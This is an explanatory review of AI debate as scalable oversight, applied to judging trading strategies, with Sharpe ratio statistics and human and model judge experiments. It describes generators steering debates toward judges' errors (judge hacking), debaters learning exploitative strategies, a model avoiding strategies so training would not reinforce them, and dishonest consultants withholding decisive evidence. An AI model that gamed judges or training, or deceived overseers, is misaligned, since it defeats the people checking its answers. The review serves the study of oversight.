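*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The critic can either win by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to individual errors, or draw one supporting claim at random and continue the debate on that claim. In the paper's example, a generator claims that most published papers support some statistical assumption. If it says that two-thirds of the papers do, and in truth no majority does, then it must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. A random draw from the papers it listed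 as supportive will therefore hit a misdescribed one at least a quarter of the time (1/6 divided by 2/3). If the generator instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, it loses, because a single error would overturn the majority and the critic would have to check all 50 papers to find it.

With two-thirds in favour, ρ is 4. In an argument with d levels, the critic has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching a false answer each time the debate runs. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that chance is 1 in 64. At that rate, the debate would have to run about 190 times, with one human judgement each time, to have a 95 percent chance of catching the error. If each claim rested on 99 others, checking everything would take about 970,000 judgements.

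This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because honesty is the best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking for answers can do substantially better on the same problem.

A model may still fail to learn the honest strategy. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models in prover-estimator debate on reading-comprehension questions. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. This is weak evidence about current systems, because the models had only one billion parameters. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to match a stronger model's answers, which is not the reward the theory specifies.

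### Judges who make mistakes

If a debate can end at any of 4,500 points, a judge who is right 99 percent of the time would be wrong at about 45 of them. A generator that could identify those points could try to steer the debate to one of them. This would be a form of judge hacking, which researchers have also observed in training.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, Irving (2025) tried to deal with such errors by assuming only that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the generator can win exactly when there is an argument for its answer that would survive that fraction of errors. Wei Dai asked in a comment how anyone could measure ε. Many of the questions have no known answers to compare with the judge's, and a fund would face this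 difficulty with every forecast.

Another safeguard is to use several judges. If three judges each have a 70 percent chance of being right and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78 percent of the time. But three managers who all built their careers on momentum strategies may make the same mistake, and then the vote adds nothing. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) examined such juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, they argue that larger panels do not help when the judges share a bias. Voudouris and colleagues also argue that a jury has to be reliable on the worst claims a debater can steer it to, but the panel experiments by Carro and colleagues measured only average performance. Open questions include whether judges should deliberate before voting and whether a jury should mix people and AI models.

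Zhang and colleagues' proof accounts for mistakes by a human judge who questions a single model without a critic. For each round, they bound how often a check can pass a false claim and how often the judge carries out the check incorrectly. The judge rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed. The chance of accepting a false claim then stays below a chosen level, whatever the model answers. Their example is a conference schedule with J requirements for speakers and rooms. If the schedule contains a conflict, checking one requirement at random will expose it with probability at least 1/J.

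More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass but also give a true claim more chances to fail. Suppose each check exposes a false claim 25 percent of the time, and the person makes a mistake in 2 percent of checks. A false claim would pass one check at most 77 percent of the time and 12 in a row at most 4 percent of the time. If the mistakes are independent and always reverse the result, a true claim would pass all 12 only 78 percent of the time. With 24 checks, a false claim would pass them all at most 0.2 percent of the time, and a true claim 62 percent of the time. The manager has to decide whether funding a bad strategy is worse than missing a good one, and by how much.

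### From a proof to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. UK AISI sketched one in 2025 for a model that a company trains by debate and then uses for its own AI research. The company would have to defend four claims:

- Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
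- At any such equilibrium, the model is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
- The error rate does not rise while the model is in use.
- Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Proofs about debate mainly support the second claim, and even for that claim the company has to assume that the human judgements are good enough. The first claim could fail if a model avoided trying certain strategies so that training would not reinforce them, and UK AISI did not know how to rule this out. The third claim depends on continuing to train the model while it is in use. UK AISI did not think a company could yet make a strong case of this kind.

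The fourth claim limits the sketch to settings where a few mistakes do little damage. A fund could try to create such a setting by limiting the money in each new strategy. A guarantee that 95 percent of approved strategies are sound would offer little protection if most of the money were in the other 5 percent.

### Two claims about a strategy

None of these papers applies its results to trading, so what follows is an inference from their assumptions. A generator might make two claims, that the backtest used only data available at the time and that the pattern will persist.

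The judge can check the claim about data one trade at a time, by comparing the date of each of the 4,500 trades with the dates on which the figures behind it became public. If the critic knows which trade used later data, one check is enough. If the critic only suspects that there is such a trade, its task is much harder, because a random check has only a 1 in 4,500 chance of finding a single bad trade. The claim is true only if none of the 4,500 trades used later data, so ρ is 4,500. With a low limit on ρ, Li and colleagues' protocol would reject this argument even if the claim were true.

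The manager could ask the generator to defend a weaker claim, such as that no more than 5 percent of the trades used later data. If the generator maintains that every trade is clean but more than 5 percent are bad, 60 random checks have at least a 95 percent chance of finding a bad one. Five percent could still matter if those trades earned most of the profit, so the analyst should check the most profitable trades more often. Li and colleagues' protocol allows this because it can give some supporting claims a higher chance of selection than others.

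The claim "This pattern will persist" also breaks down into parts, but those parts are forecasts too. The generator might argue that investors will keep reacting slowly to good news, that few other funds will adopt the strategy, and that trading costs will stay low. However finely the generator splits these forecasts, none of the parts is a fact that the judge can inspect today. Zhang and colleagues' method does not help either, because no check available today has a known chance of exposing the claim if it is false.

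The debate could still end with the manager giving an opinion. The proofs for both prover-estimator debate and Li and colleagues' protocol treat the judge's yes-or-no answers as correct. The theorems would therefore apply even if the manager ruled on whether other funds will crowd into the strategy, but they would guarantee only that the verdict follows from the manager's opinions. If the manager is wrong about other funds, even a perfectly conducted debate can approve a losing strategy.

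Asking the debaters for probabilities does not remove this problem, and those probabilities then have to be scored. Suppose the pattern has a 60 percent chance of persisting, and the critic says 60 percent while the generator says 95 percent. If the forecast closer to the outcome wins, the generator wins whenever the pattern persists, which is 60 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by using a scoring rule that gives a debater the best expected score for reporting the probability it believes. In trading, though, the manager would have to decide before the score was known.

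The manager can instead ask for a claim about the past that is relevant to future returns. Suppose the generator reports that the same rule made money in 14 of 20 other countries, and the manager wants to know whether it made money in a majority of them. If it did not, at least 4 of the 14 results must be wrong, so checking one of the 14 at random would find an error with a probability of at least 4/14, or about 29 percent. A debate could settle this claim with a modest number of checks, but the manager would still have to decide how useful the record is for predicting future returns.

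## How little a track record tells the judge

Luck dominates returns over any period that a manager is likely to wait. Even a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 earns less than the risk-free rate in about three years out of ten. Returns alone, whether from the backtest or from a year of trading with a small sum, are therefore a poor substitute for weighing arguments and forecasts.

### The sampling error of a Sharpe ratio

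A measured Sharpe ratio is an estimate of an unobserved true ratio. In *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, Lo (2002) derived the estimate's standard error, which measures how far it is likely to be from the true ratio. If returns are independent and normally distributed, the standard error of an annual ratio is √((1 + SR²/2q) / y), where SR is the true ratio, q is the number of returns per year and y is the number of years. With daily returns and a true ratio of 0.5, SR²/2q is only about 0.0005, so the standard error is about 1/√y. It is 1 after one year, 0.5 after four years and 0.25 after sixteen. Recording returns daily instead of monthly barely changes the standard error.

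Researchers often want a result at least two standard errors above zero. A worthless strategy, with a true Sharpe ratio of 0, reaches that level by luck about 2 percent of the time. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of SR reaches it on average after y years, where SR × √y = 2, so y = (2/SR)².

| True Sharpe ratio | Years to reach two standard errors on average | Years for an 80 percent chance of reaching it |
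|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

Published tests of trading systems built on language models are often far shorter. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) list several that lasted three to eight months. After three months, the standard error is 2.

Even a long record that passes the test leaves a good deal of doubt about whether the strategy works. Suppose 5 of every 100 proposals have a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the other 95 are worthless, and all have a 16-year record. Two or three of the good ones and about two of the worthless ones would pass. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, describes five common errors, one of which is confusing the result of a significance test with the probability that a strategy works.

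The formula also does not account for turbulent days tending to come together, or for extreme returns being more common than a bell curve implies. López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, derived a different standard error for such returns. A harder problem is that a strategy may not stay equally good for 16 years. Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, cites a study of 97 published patterns in share returns. Returns from these patterns were 26 percent lower on data outside the original studies, and 58 percent lower after publication.

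### Choosing the best of many backtests

A backtest gives the manager years of data at once, but it may be the best of many, as in the worked debate. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how good the best of N independent, worthless strategies will look on average. In standard errors, the answer is approximately

(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)),

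where γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With ten strategies and one year of data, the best one shows an average Sharpe ratio of 1.57.

For 200 strategies the figure is about 2.75 standard errors. With five years of data, one standard error is 1/√5, or 0.447, so the best of the 200 shows a ratio of about 2.75 × 0.447 = 1.2. The strategy in the worked debate had the same ratio before costs. If the generator had run only one backtest, a ratio of 1.2 would have been impressive, because a worthless strategy reaches it about 4 times in 1,000. With 200 independent backtests of worthless strategies, the chance that at least one reaches it is about 52 percent.

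Bailey and colleagues also used the formula to calculate how many attempts a given amount of data can support. With five years of data, a researcher who tries more than 45 independent versions should expect to find one with a ratio of 1 even if all of them are worthless.

In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) studied models that forecast share prices from news. They fixed their analysis in advance and set aside seven months of 2026 prices as test data, which they opened only once. Trading conditions they had selected on two quarters of 2025 data had shown Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8, but failed on the test data.

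### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and Lopez de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for both selection and returns that do not follow a bell curve. The first step sets a threshold, SR₀, equal to the expression above multiplied by √V, where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials. The second step compares the observed ratio with that threshold:

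DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4) )

SR and SR₀ are ratios per period, such as per day, and T is the number of returns. The skewness γ₃ measures whether large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis γ₄ measures how common extreme returns are. Φ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, which is usually required to be at least 0.95. At 0.95, a strategy whose true ratio equalled SR₀ would do this well only 5 percent of the time.

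For a Sharpe ratio of 1.2 over five years, the deflated figure is above 0.99 if the generator ran one backtest and about 0.47 if it ran 200 independent ones. The generator's variants may be much alike, in which case they count as fewer independent trials. If they amounted to 20 with the same spread of results, the figure would be just under 0.8, which still falls short.

The critic should therefore demand the number of trials and their results. The manager can calculate the other inputs from the returns in the backtest, but needs the fund's log for these two. Bailey and colleagues observed that analysts rarely report the number of trials. The count should include trials from abandoned ideas and earlier sessions. If the manager hears ten debates and funds the strategy with the best backtest, the trials behind the other nine count too. But a log cannot capture every trial, because the generator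 may have learned the idea from published research, which is the result of many people's searches.

In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) built a system that automatically records every trial. A language model proposed 100 strategies, and the best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 over five years. With 102 trials in the log, the threshold was 1.21 and the deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86. Over the next four years, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18, compared with 0.60 for holding the shares. Those four years do not prove the strategy worthless, because the 95 percent confidence interval for its Sharpe ratio ran from about −0.8 to 1.1.

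The correction can also reject good strategies. With 200 independent trials and five years of data, a strategy needs a measured ratio of about 2.0 to reach 0.95. A strategy with a true ratio of 1, which most managers would be glad to have, would show a ratio that high only about 1.5 percent of the time.

Zheng measured this drawback in simulations with 40 strategies, five of which had a real advantage. When the advantage was weak, averaging about 1.4 standard errors, the strategy with the best backtest was worthless 24 percent of the time. Requiring that strategy to pass four tests, including a deflated figure of 0.95, eliminated these mistakes, but fewer than 5 percent of the simulations ended in an approval. When the advantage was about twice as large, the strategy with the best backtest was worthless only 1 percent of the time, yet the tests still prevented an approval in 40 percent of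 simulations.

Zheng also found that when the tests used total returns, they rejected every strategy, even those with a strong advantage, because market-wide movements hid the difference. A manager assessing a strategy that only buys shares should apply the correction to its return above the market's.

Passing statistical tests may be a poor guide to a strategy's later performance. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) combines the deflated Sharpe ratio with related tests into a grade called MinervaScore. According to Zheng, the grade was calibrated on 359,062 backtests, but in a test on real markets it had almost no correlation (0.013) with later performance.

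### Backtests that contain the future

Deflation corrects for selection among valid backtests, but it cannot detect look-ahead, where a backtest uses information that was not available at the time. Gencay showed this by giving a strategy the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was about 35 in the first period and 51 in the second, and its deflated figure was 1.00. A ratio that high would make any manager suspicious, but a smaller leak could produce a believable ratio and still pass.

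Survivorship bias, the omission of companies that failed or left the market, usually has a smaller effect. The review by Li, Kim and colleagues cites estimates of 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points of return a year. For a strategy with 10 percent volatility, the higher figure would add 0.09 to the Sharpe ratio. The bias is hard to avoid. Gencay used a current list of large companies because a complete panel required commercial data, and disclosed that this made the strategies being tested look better than they were.

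Language models add another kind of look-ahead, because their training data may cover the test period. The danger is greatest when the model makes each trade itself, for example based on that day's news. But a model that writes fixed rules may also choose them based on training data about what did well in that period.

Telling the model to ignore later events does not work. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to predict whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5 percent in each quarter, and told it to use no information from after 2010. It was right 97.6 percent of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0 percent for later quarters within its training period, but only 40 percent for quarters after its training data ended. They also proved that forecasts for the training period, however many there are, cannot be used to tell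 skill from memory.

Models can often recognize a company even after its name is removed. Dehkordi and colleagues removed companies' names, people and dates from news stories, then asked commercial models to pick the right company from four in the same industry. They were right in 62 to 74 percent of cases, compared with a baseline of 28 percent. Dates also affect models' output. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave models economic data with the true date, a false date or no date. All six 2026 models tested became more pessimistic when given the date of a past crisis, even if the data came from another time.

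A critic can test for memorization directly. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) asks a model whether a company's shares rose on a particular day, giving it only the company and the date. Kodak's shares, for example, rose as much as 318 percent in one day in July 2020 after news of a loan. A model that has memorized the coverage will answer confidently, while one with no training data from that date should decline to answer. The critic could ask the same kind of question about the days when the strategy made most of its money.

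Estimates of how much memory inflates results vary. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, found that the Sharpe ratios of five trading systems fell by 51 to 62 percent from a half-year period before the model's training cutoff to one after it. Noise could account for much of a change between such short periods. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, report that a model trained only on text published before the test period reached a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models. This suggests that more than half of the apparent predictability was genuine.

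Returns from after the training cutoff are the safest data, but a new model never has many of them. If a model's training data end in January 2026 and a manager consults it that December, the manager has less than a year of clean returns, and the standard error of the annualized Sharpe ratio is still about 1.

### Scoring judges by returns

The same noise affects researchers testing whether debate helps a judge choose strategies. Suppose the judge chooses between two strategies with independent returns, equal volatility σ, and true Sharpe ratios of 0.5 and 0. Over a year, the difference between their returns averages 0.5σ and has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. The better strategy therefore finishes ahead with probability Φ(0.5/√2), or about 64 percent.

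A judge who always chose the better strategy would look only 64 percent accurate. A researcher would need about 100 independent comparisons to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing this judge from one who guessed at random, at the usual 5 percent significance level. A judge who chose correctly 75 percent of the time would look 57 percent accurate, and the researcher would need about 400 comparisons.

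Comparing two methods of oversight is harder still. Suppose judges choose the better strategy 75 percent of the time after a debate and 65 percent of the time after a consultancy. Measured by one-year returns, their accuracy would be about 57 and 54 percent, and a researcher would need about 5,000 comparisons per method to detect the difference. If the correct answers were known, about 330 per method would be enough.

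Independent comparisons are also hard to collect, because strategies that trade in the same year face the same market. One bad year for momentum could decide dozens of comparisons at once. Waiting longer helps, but slowly. The better strategy is ahead 76 percent of the time after four years and 92 percent after sixteen. Comparing strategies that hold mostly the same shares removes more noise. If their returns have a correlation of 0.9, the better one is ahead 87 percent of the time after one year, but strategies that similar will rarely differ by 0.5 in their true ratios.

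Researchers could avoid the wait by staging debates about past years, but the models might have memorized what happened. If a critic correctly attacked a losing strategy, it might be drawing on memorized data about the strategy's losses, and the judge's accuracy would partly measure the critic's memorization.

### Yardsticks with less noise

One alternative is to insert a known fault into a sound backtest, such as using a price one day too early, and ask the judge whether to trust the result. The researcher can score the answer immediately. Some backtests must have no planted fault, or a judge who rejected everything would get a perfect score. This method tests whether debate exposes faulty backtests, but not whether it helps judges choose among sound ones.

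Researchers can test that choice in simulated markets, because they decide which strategies have a real advantage. Zheng's simulations included a control rule that approved strategies at random, but at the same rate as the tests. The same control would be useful in studies of debate. Debate might simply make managers approve fewer strategies, which would reduce the number of bad ones even if the managers learned nothing from the arguments. Comparing the managers' decisions with random approvals at the same rate would reveal this.

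The design of the simulation matters, however. When Zheng used 29 real investment funds as the candidates and gave some of them an artificial advantage, choosing the best record was always right, and the tests only caused missed opportunities. A simulated market may also contain no investors whose behaviour explains a pattern, in which case a debate about why the pattern should last has no correct answer.

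Judges can also give probabilities for many dated claims, such as whether trading costs will stay below 0.2 percent next month. These are commonly scored with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. For the pair of strategies above, a judge who correctly gave the better one a 64 percent chance of winning would average about 0.23, so it would still take many claims about annual returns to distinguish this judge from one who always answers 50 percent. Claims about costs or the supply of shares to borrow depend less on luck.

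A large number of forecasts can contain less information than it seems to. Dehkordi and colleagues' locked test had 13,748 cases in which a model read a company's news before the market opened, but they fell on only 140 trading days. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) describes several ongoing tests that ask models about events that have not yet happened, because the models' training data cannot contain the outcomes.

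## Experiments with human judges

Scoring judges by later returns takes thousands of comparisons. The experiments with human judges avoid this by using questions with known answers, about short stories, science, law or surgery, though none about trading. Judges who followed a debate were most accurate, at 84 to 88 percent, when the debaters could quote from a text that settled the question. They were right 58 percent of the time in a 2026 experiment that had no such text and in which half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

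### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

In most of the early work, a judge chooses between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story of roughly 5,000 words. Only the debaters can read the story.

Parrish and colleagues published the first attempts in two 2022 papers, but neither single-turn nor two-turn debates helped people answer hard questions of this type. Carro and colleagues attribute this to short debates without full access to the information.

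*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a positive result with longer debates and better debaters. Its 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and 12 of them were members of New York University's debate team. Debaters could write 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. The software marked genuine quotations, so debaters could choose misleading passages but could not make up quotations. The judge could question both sides and decided when to end the debate.

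Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of 154 debates. They did so in 74 percent of 96 consultancies, in which a single debater argued for an answer that was wrong half of the time. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. The debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies, and judges in the debates saw an average of only 3.5 percent of the story. Michael and colleagues estimated that the best achievable accuracy was about 92.5 percent because some questions were ambiguous.

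The judges also gave a probability for each answer. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round they asked for. A judge who answered 50-50 at the start and stopped would have scored −1. The average score was −0.89 after a debate and −1.24 after a consultancy. Judges who heard a single consultant therefore scored worse on average than if they had answered 50-50 at the start, even though they picked the right answer three times in four.

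This score can be read as the result of a bet in which the judge splits a sum of money between the two answers according to the stated probabilities, and the money on the right answer doubles. Ignoring the penalty for extra rounds, the judges' average scores correspond to a compound gain of roughly 15 percent per question after a debate and a loss of a few percent after a consultancy. Someone who puts 99 percent on the wrong answer keeps only 2 percent of the money, so a few such mistakes cancel the gains from many correct verdicts, as they would for a manager who invests more when more confident.

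Michael and colleagues ran the experiment again with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in place of the human debaters. Debate no longer did better than consultancy, with judges 78 percent accurate in debates and 80 percent in consultancies. As a consultant, GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74 percent when it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right only 60 percent of the time. An opponent adds little if the judge can already tell when the consultant is wrong. The comparisons are imperfect because the consultancies and the GPT-4 sessions started months after the first debates, and the pool of debaters changed in the meantime.

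A year later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4-Turbo do the debating. The model wrote 16 drafts of every turn, and a second model picked the most persuasive. Each debate lasted three rounds, with 150 words per side in each round, and software again verified the quotations. The 21 human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate and 78 percent after a consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 percent of the time. Khan and colleagues had selected the judges from an initial group of 30, keeping those who agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well.

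Debate beat consultancy by ten points in both studies, but both used the same kind of question. Julian Michael named this as the main caveat in an October 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. He added that Google DeepMind had found no benefit on several tasks without a hidden text, though the judge was a model.

### Judges who start with a false belief

In 91 percent of the debates in the 2023 experiment, the judges began with a probability between 45 and 55 percent, because they had not read the story and had no opinion about its plot. A manager judging a trading strategy, however, usually already has views on momentum or interest rates.

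In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs to assess claims about COVID-19 and climate change through debate or consultancy. Debate helped these judges too, although the gains were smaller than those Carro and colleagues later measured. Carro and colleagues' judges also started from lower accuracy.

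Carro and colleagues picked ten scientific and technical developments that few people follow closely, such as nuclear fusion, very fast supercomputers and mirror-image molecules. They recruited about 690 people online and kept the answers of 507, excluding those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Each person saw one debate or consultancy, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued every side.

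One topic was supersonic aircraft. Participants first said whether people have ever built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two accounts of US policy in the 1970s. Either the government banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market, or it paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read the debate and answered again. The debaters had no text to quote from, and participants were told not to look anything up.

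Before the debate, 41.3 percent of the answers were right, which is worse than guessing, because of how the experiment was designed. Carro and colleagues sorted people by their answer to the broad question and randomly removed some members of any group that was too large, so about half of the judges in the debates held the false belief. They had also written each narrow falsehood to fit the broad one. A person who thinks that supersonic airliners never flew will naturally conclude that there was nothing to ban. Judges with the false belief chose the right narrow statement 20 percent of the time and the other judges did so 62 percent of the time, which averages to 41 percent.

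| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Debate, judges with the true broad belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 55 | 66 |
| Debate, judges with the false broad belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 61 | 70 |
| Debate, then a different question on the topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 | 57 |
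| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |

In the debate condition, 19 of the 92 judges switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. That imbalance is too large to attribute to chance. In the consultancy condition, 16 of the 80 judges switched to the right statement and 18 switched away from it.

The final accuracy of 57.6 percent, or 53 of 92 people, is still modest. Random guessing would do at least as well about 9 percent of the time. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that debate improved judges' low initial accuracy, but only weak evidence that they ended up better than chance. Judges with the false belief were still wrong more than half the time.

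The comparison with consultancy is also less decisive than the headline figures suggest. The final accuracies differ by 9 points, and groups of this size would differ by that much about one time in four if the methods were equally good. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more errors to correct.

The fourth row of the table is for judges who answered a question that the debate they read had not covered. After the debate about US policy, for example, they might say whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial or test flight. These judges did about as well as those who answered the question under debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit extends to related questions, but the margin of error on the difference runs from −15 to +13 points.

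Consultancy raised judges' confidence by 16 points without improving accuracy, whereas confidence after a debate was somewhat predictive of accuracy. Of the judges who read a debate, including those who then discussed it with other people, 61.3 percent were right. Among those with a confidence of at least 75, 74.0 percent were right. Raising the threshold to 85 gave 75.0 percent but left only about a quarter of the judges. A manager could fund a strategy only after a confident verdict, but this would leave most debates undecided.

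### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. After the fact, they grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three. With majority voting, the panels' accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. When each vote was weighted by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the highest figure for human judges in the experiment. The final figures for the two voting rules differ by only two panels.

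About 59 percent of the judges in the conditions that supplied the panels were right after the debate. If their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right about 63 percent of the time, which would account for most of the panels' advantage over a single judge.

The weighted vote was right in 44 percent of panels where at least two of the three members held the false broad belief, and in 86 percent of panels where at least two held the true one. Panel membership mattered far more than the voting rule, but a fund usually cannot know beforehand which of its managers hold the false belief.

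Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy in two conditions, though confidence rose in both. In one condition, groups of two to four people talked in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes after the debate, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0 percent before they talked and 62.2 percent afterwards, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, each person talked with two models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which could easily be chance, and confidence rose by 5 points. An investment committee that discusses a proposal after the debate might also become more confident without being better informed. It would lose nothing by collecting written votes before the discussion.

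### The same debates with models as judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight models, all weaker on standard benchmarks than the debater and well behind the best models of late 2026. The results were mixed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The scores of three other commercial models barely changed.

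These models had probably learned the relevant science in training, so they started with few errors to correct. To make them more like the human judges, Carro and colleagues instructed each model to hold either the true or the false broad belief. Debate reinforced whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 had been given, raising its accuracy from 91 to 93 percent with the true belief and lowering it from 13 to 8 percent with the false one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected itself somewhat, with accuracy rising from 4 to 20 percent with the false belief. The researchers also told the models to change their view if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

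The small open models were also sensitive to the order of the arguments. Without any assigned belief, Gemma-3-4B was right 68 percent of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first and 27 percent when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4, which Carro and colleagues tested with assigned beliefs, showed no order effect.

In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, discussion led to conformity. Members who disagreed with the majority of a three-member panel changed their answer 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for members of the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, dissenters changed their answer 54 percent of the time and majority members 5 percent, and accuracy dropped from 49 to 44 percent. Dissenters who were right gave in somewhat more often than those who were wrong, but the difference could be due to chance. Discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64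 percent in seven-member panels that mixed different models and personas, though Carro and colleagues could not tell whether the variety of models or of personas was responsible.

They tentatively explain the contrast between people and models by proposing that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and less when it has to overturn a belief. They are cautious because people and models differ in many other ways.

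### Deferring to the model

Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85 percent of the time without any debate. A participant allowed to copy its answer would very probably have beaten most of the people who read a debate. Copying doesn't work as oversight, because it fails whenever the model's answer is mistaken or deceptive. But a busy manager may well do it, so it is a natural baseline for any method that takes more effort.

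*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) used this standard. It first re-examined the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. On the general-knowledge questions, people who answered correctly had taken fewer turns (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and accuracy was highest when people had not questioned the model at all. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered what they knew and copied the model on the rest, which would produce good scores even if they could not tell when the model was wrong. The pattern did not appear on questions about long stories.

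In their pilot experiment, 192 people answered hard questions with two possible answers and could consult GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. Half also read one argument for each answer, a very short form of debate. These people were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for those who only chatted with the model. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time. The 2-point gap between the model and the people who read debates could be due to chance, so the pilot shows no benefit over copying the model's answers but doesn't show that the debates did harm.

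In the main experiment, which did not involve debate, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer, revised the probability, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, and gave a final probability. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

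GPT-4 was right on 75 percent of the questions. After about 16 hours of research each, participants without the list were right on 74 percent and participants with it on 73 percent. Their research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. When they found no contradiction, many took that as confirmation. One participant, struggling with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

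The list of points was part of the problem. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39 percent of its suggestions would have led a layperson towards the right answer. A manager who asks the generator how to check its own backtest could have the same problem, which is a good reason to have a critic choose the checks.

Recchia and colleagues did not test debates of several rounds, and their models are old, but they pointed out a gap in the evidence that still matters. They knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy, where a leading model defends its own answer. The ten-point leads in the story experiments are over consultants who were assigned an answer to defend. Recchia also co-authored Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026), *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight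 strategy*, which is about where unstructured debate stops helping.

### What the judges responded to

Evidence the judge could verify seems to have mattered, but judges who were given more of it did not reach better verdicts. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two human debaters did together, but their judges still did worse. A dishonest consultant can quote the story accurately and leave out the passage that decides the question, while an opponent in a debate has a strong incentive to quote that passage.

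Michael and colleagues reviewed every wrong verdict and recorded its causes, often more than one per case. In the consultancies that judges got wrong, the most common problem was that the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which happened in 52 percent of cases. In the debates they got wrong, the most common problem was that the honest debater did not use important evidence, which happened in 46 percent. Judges also overlooked a clear argument in 38 percent of these debates and followed a false intuition in 29 percent.

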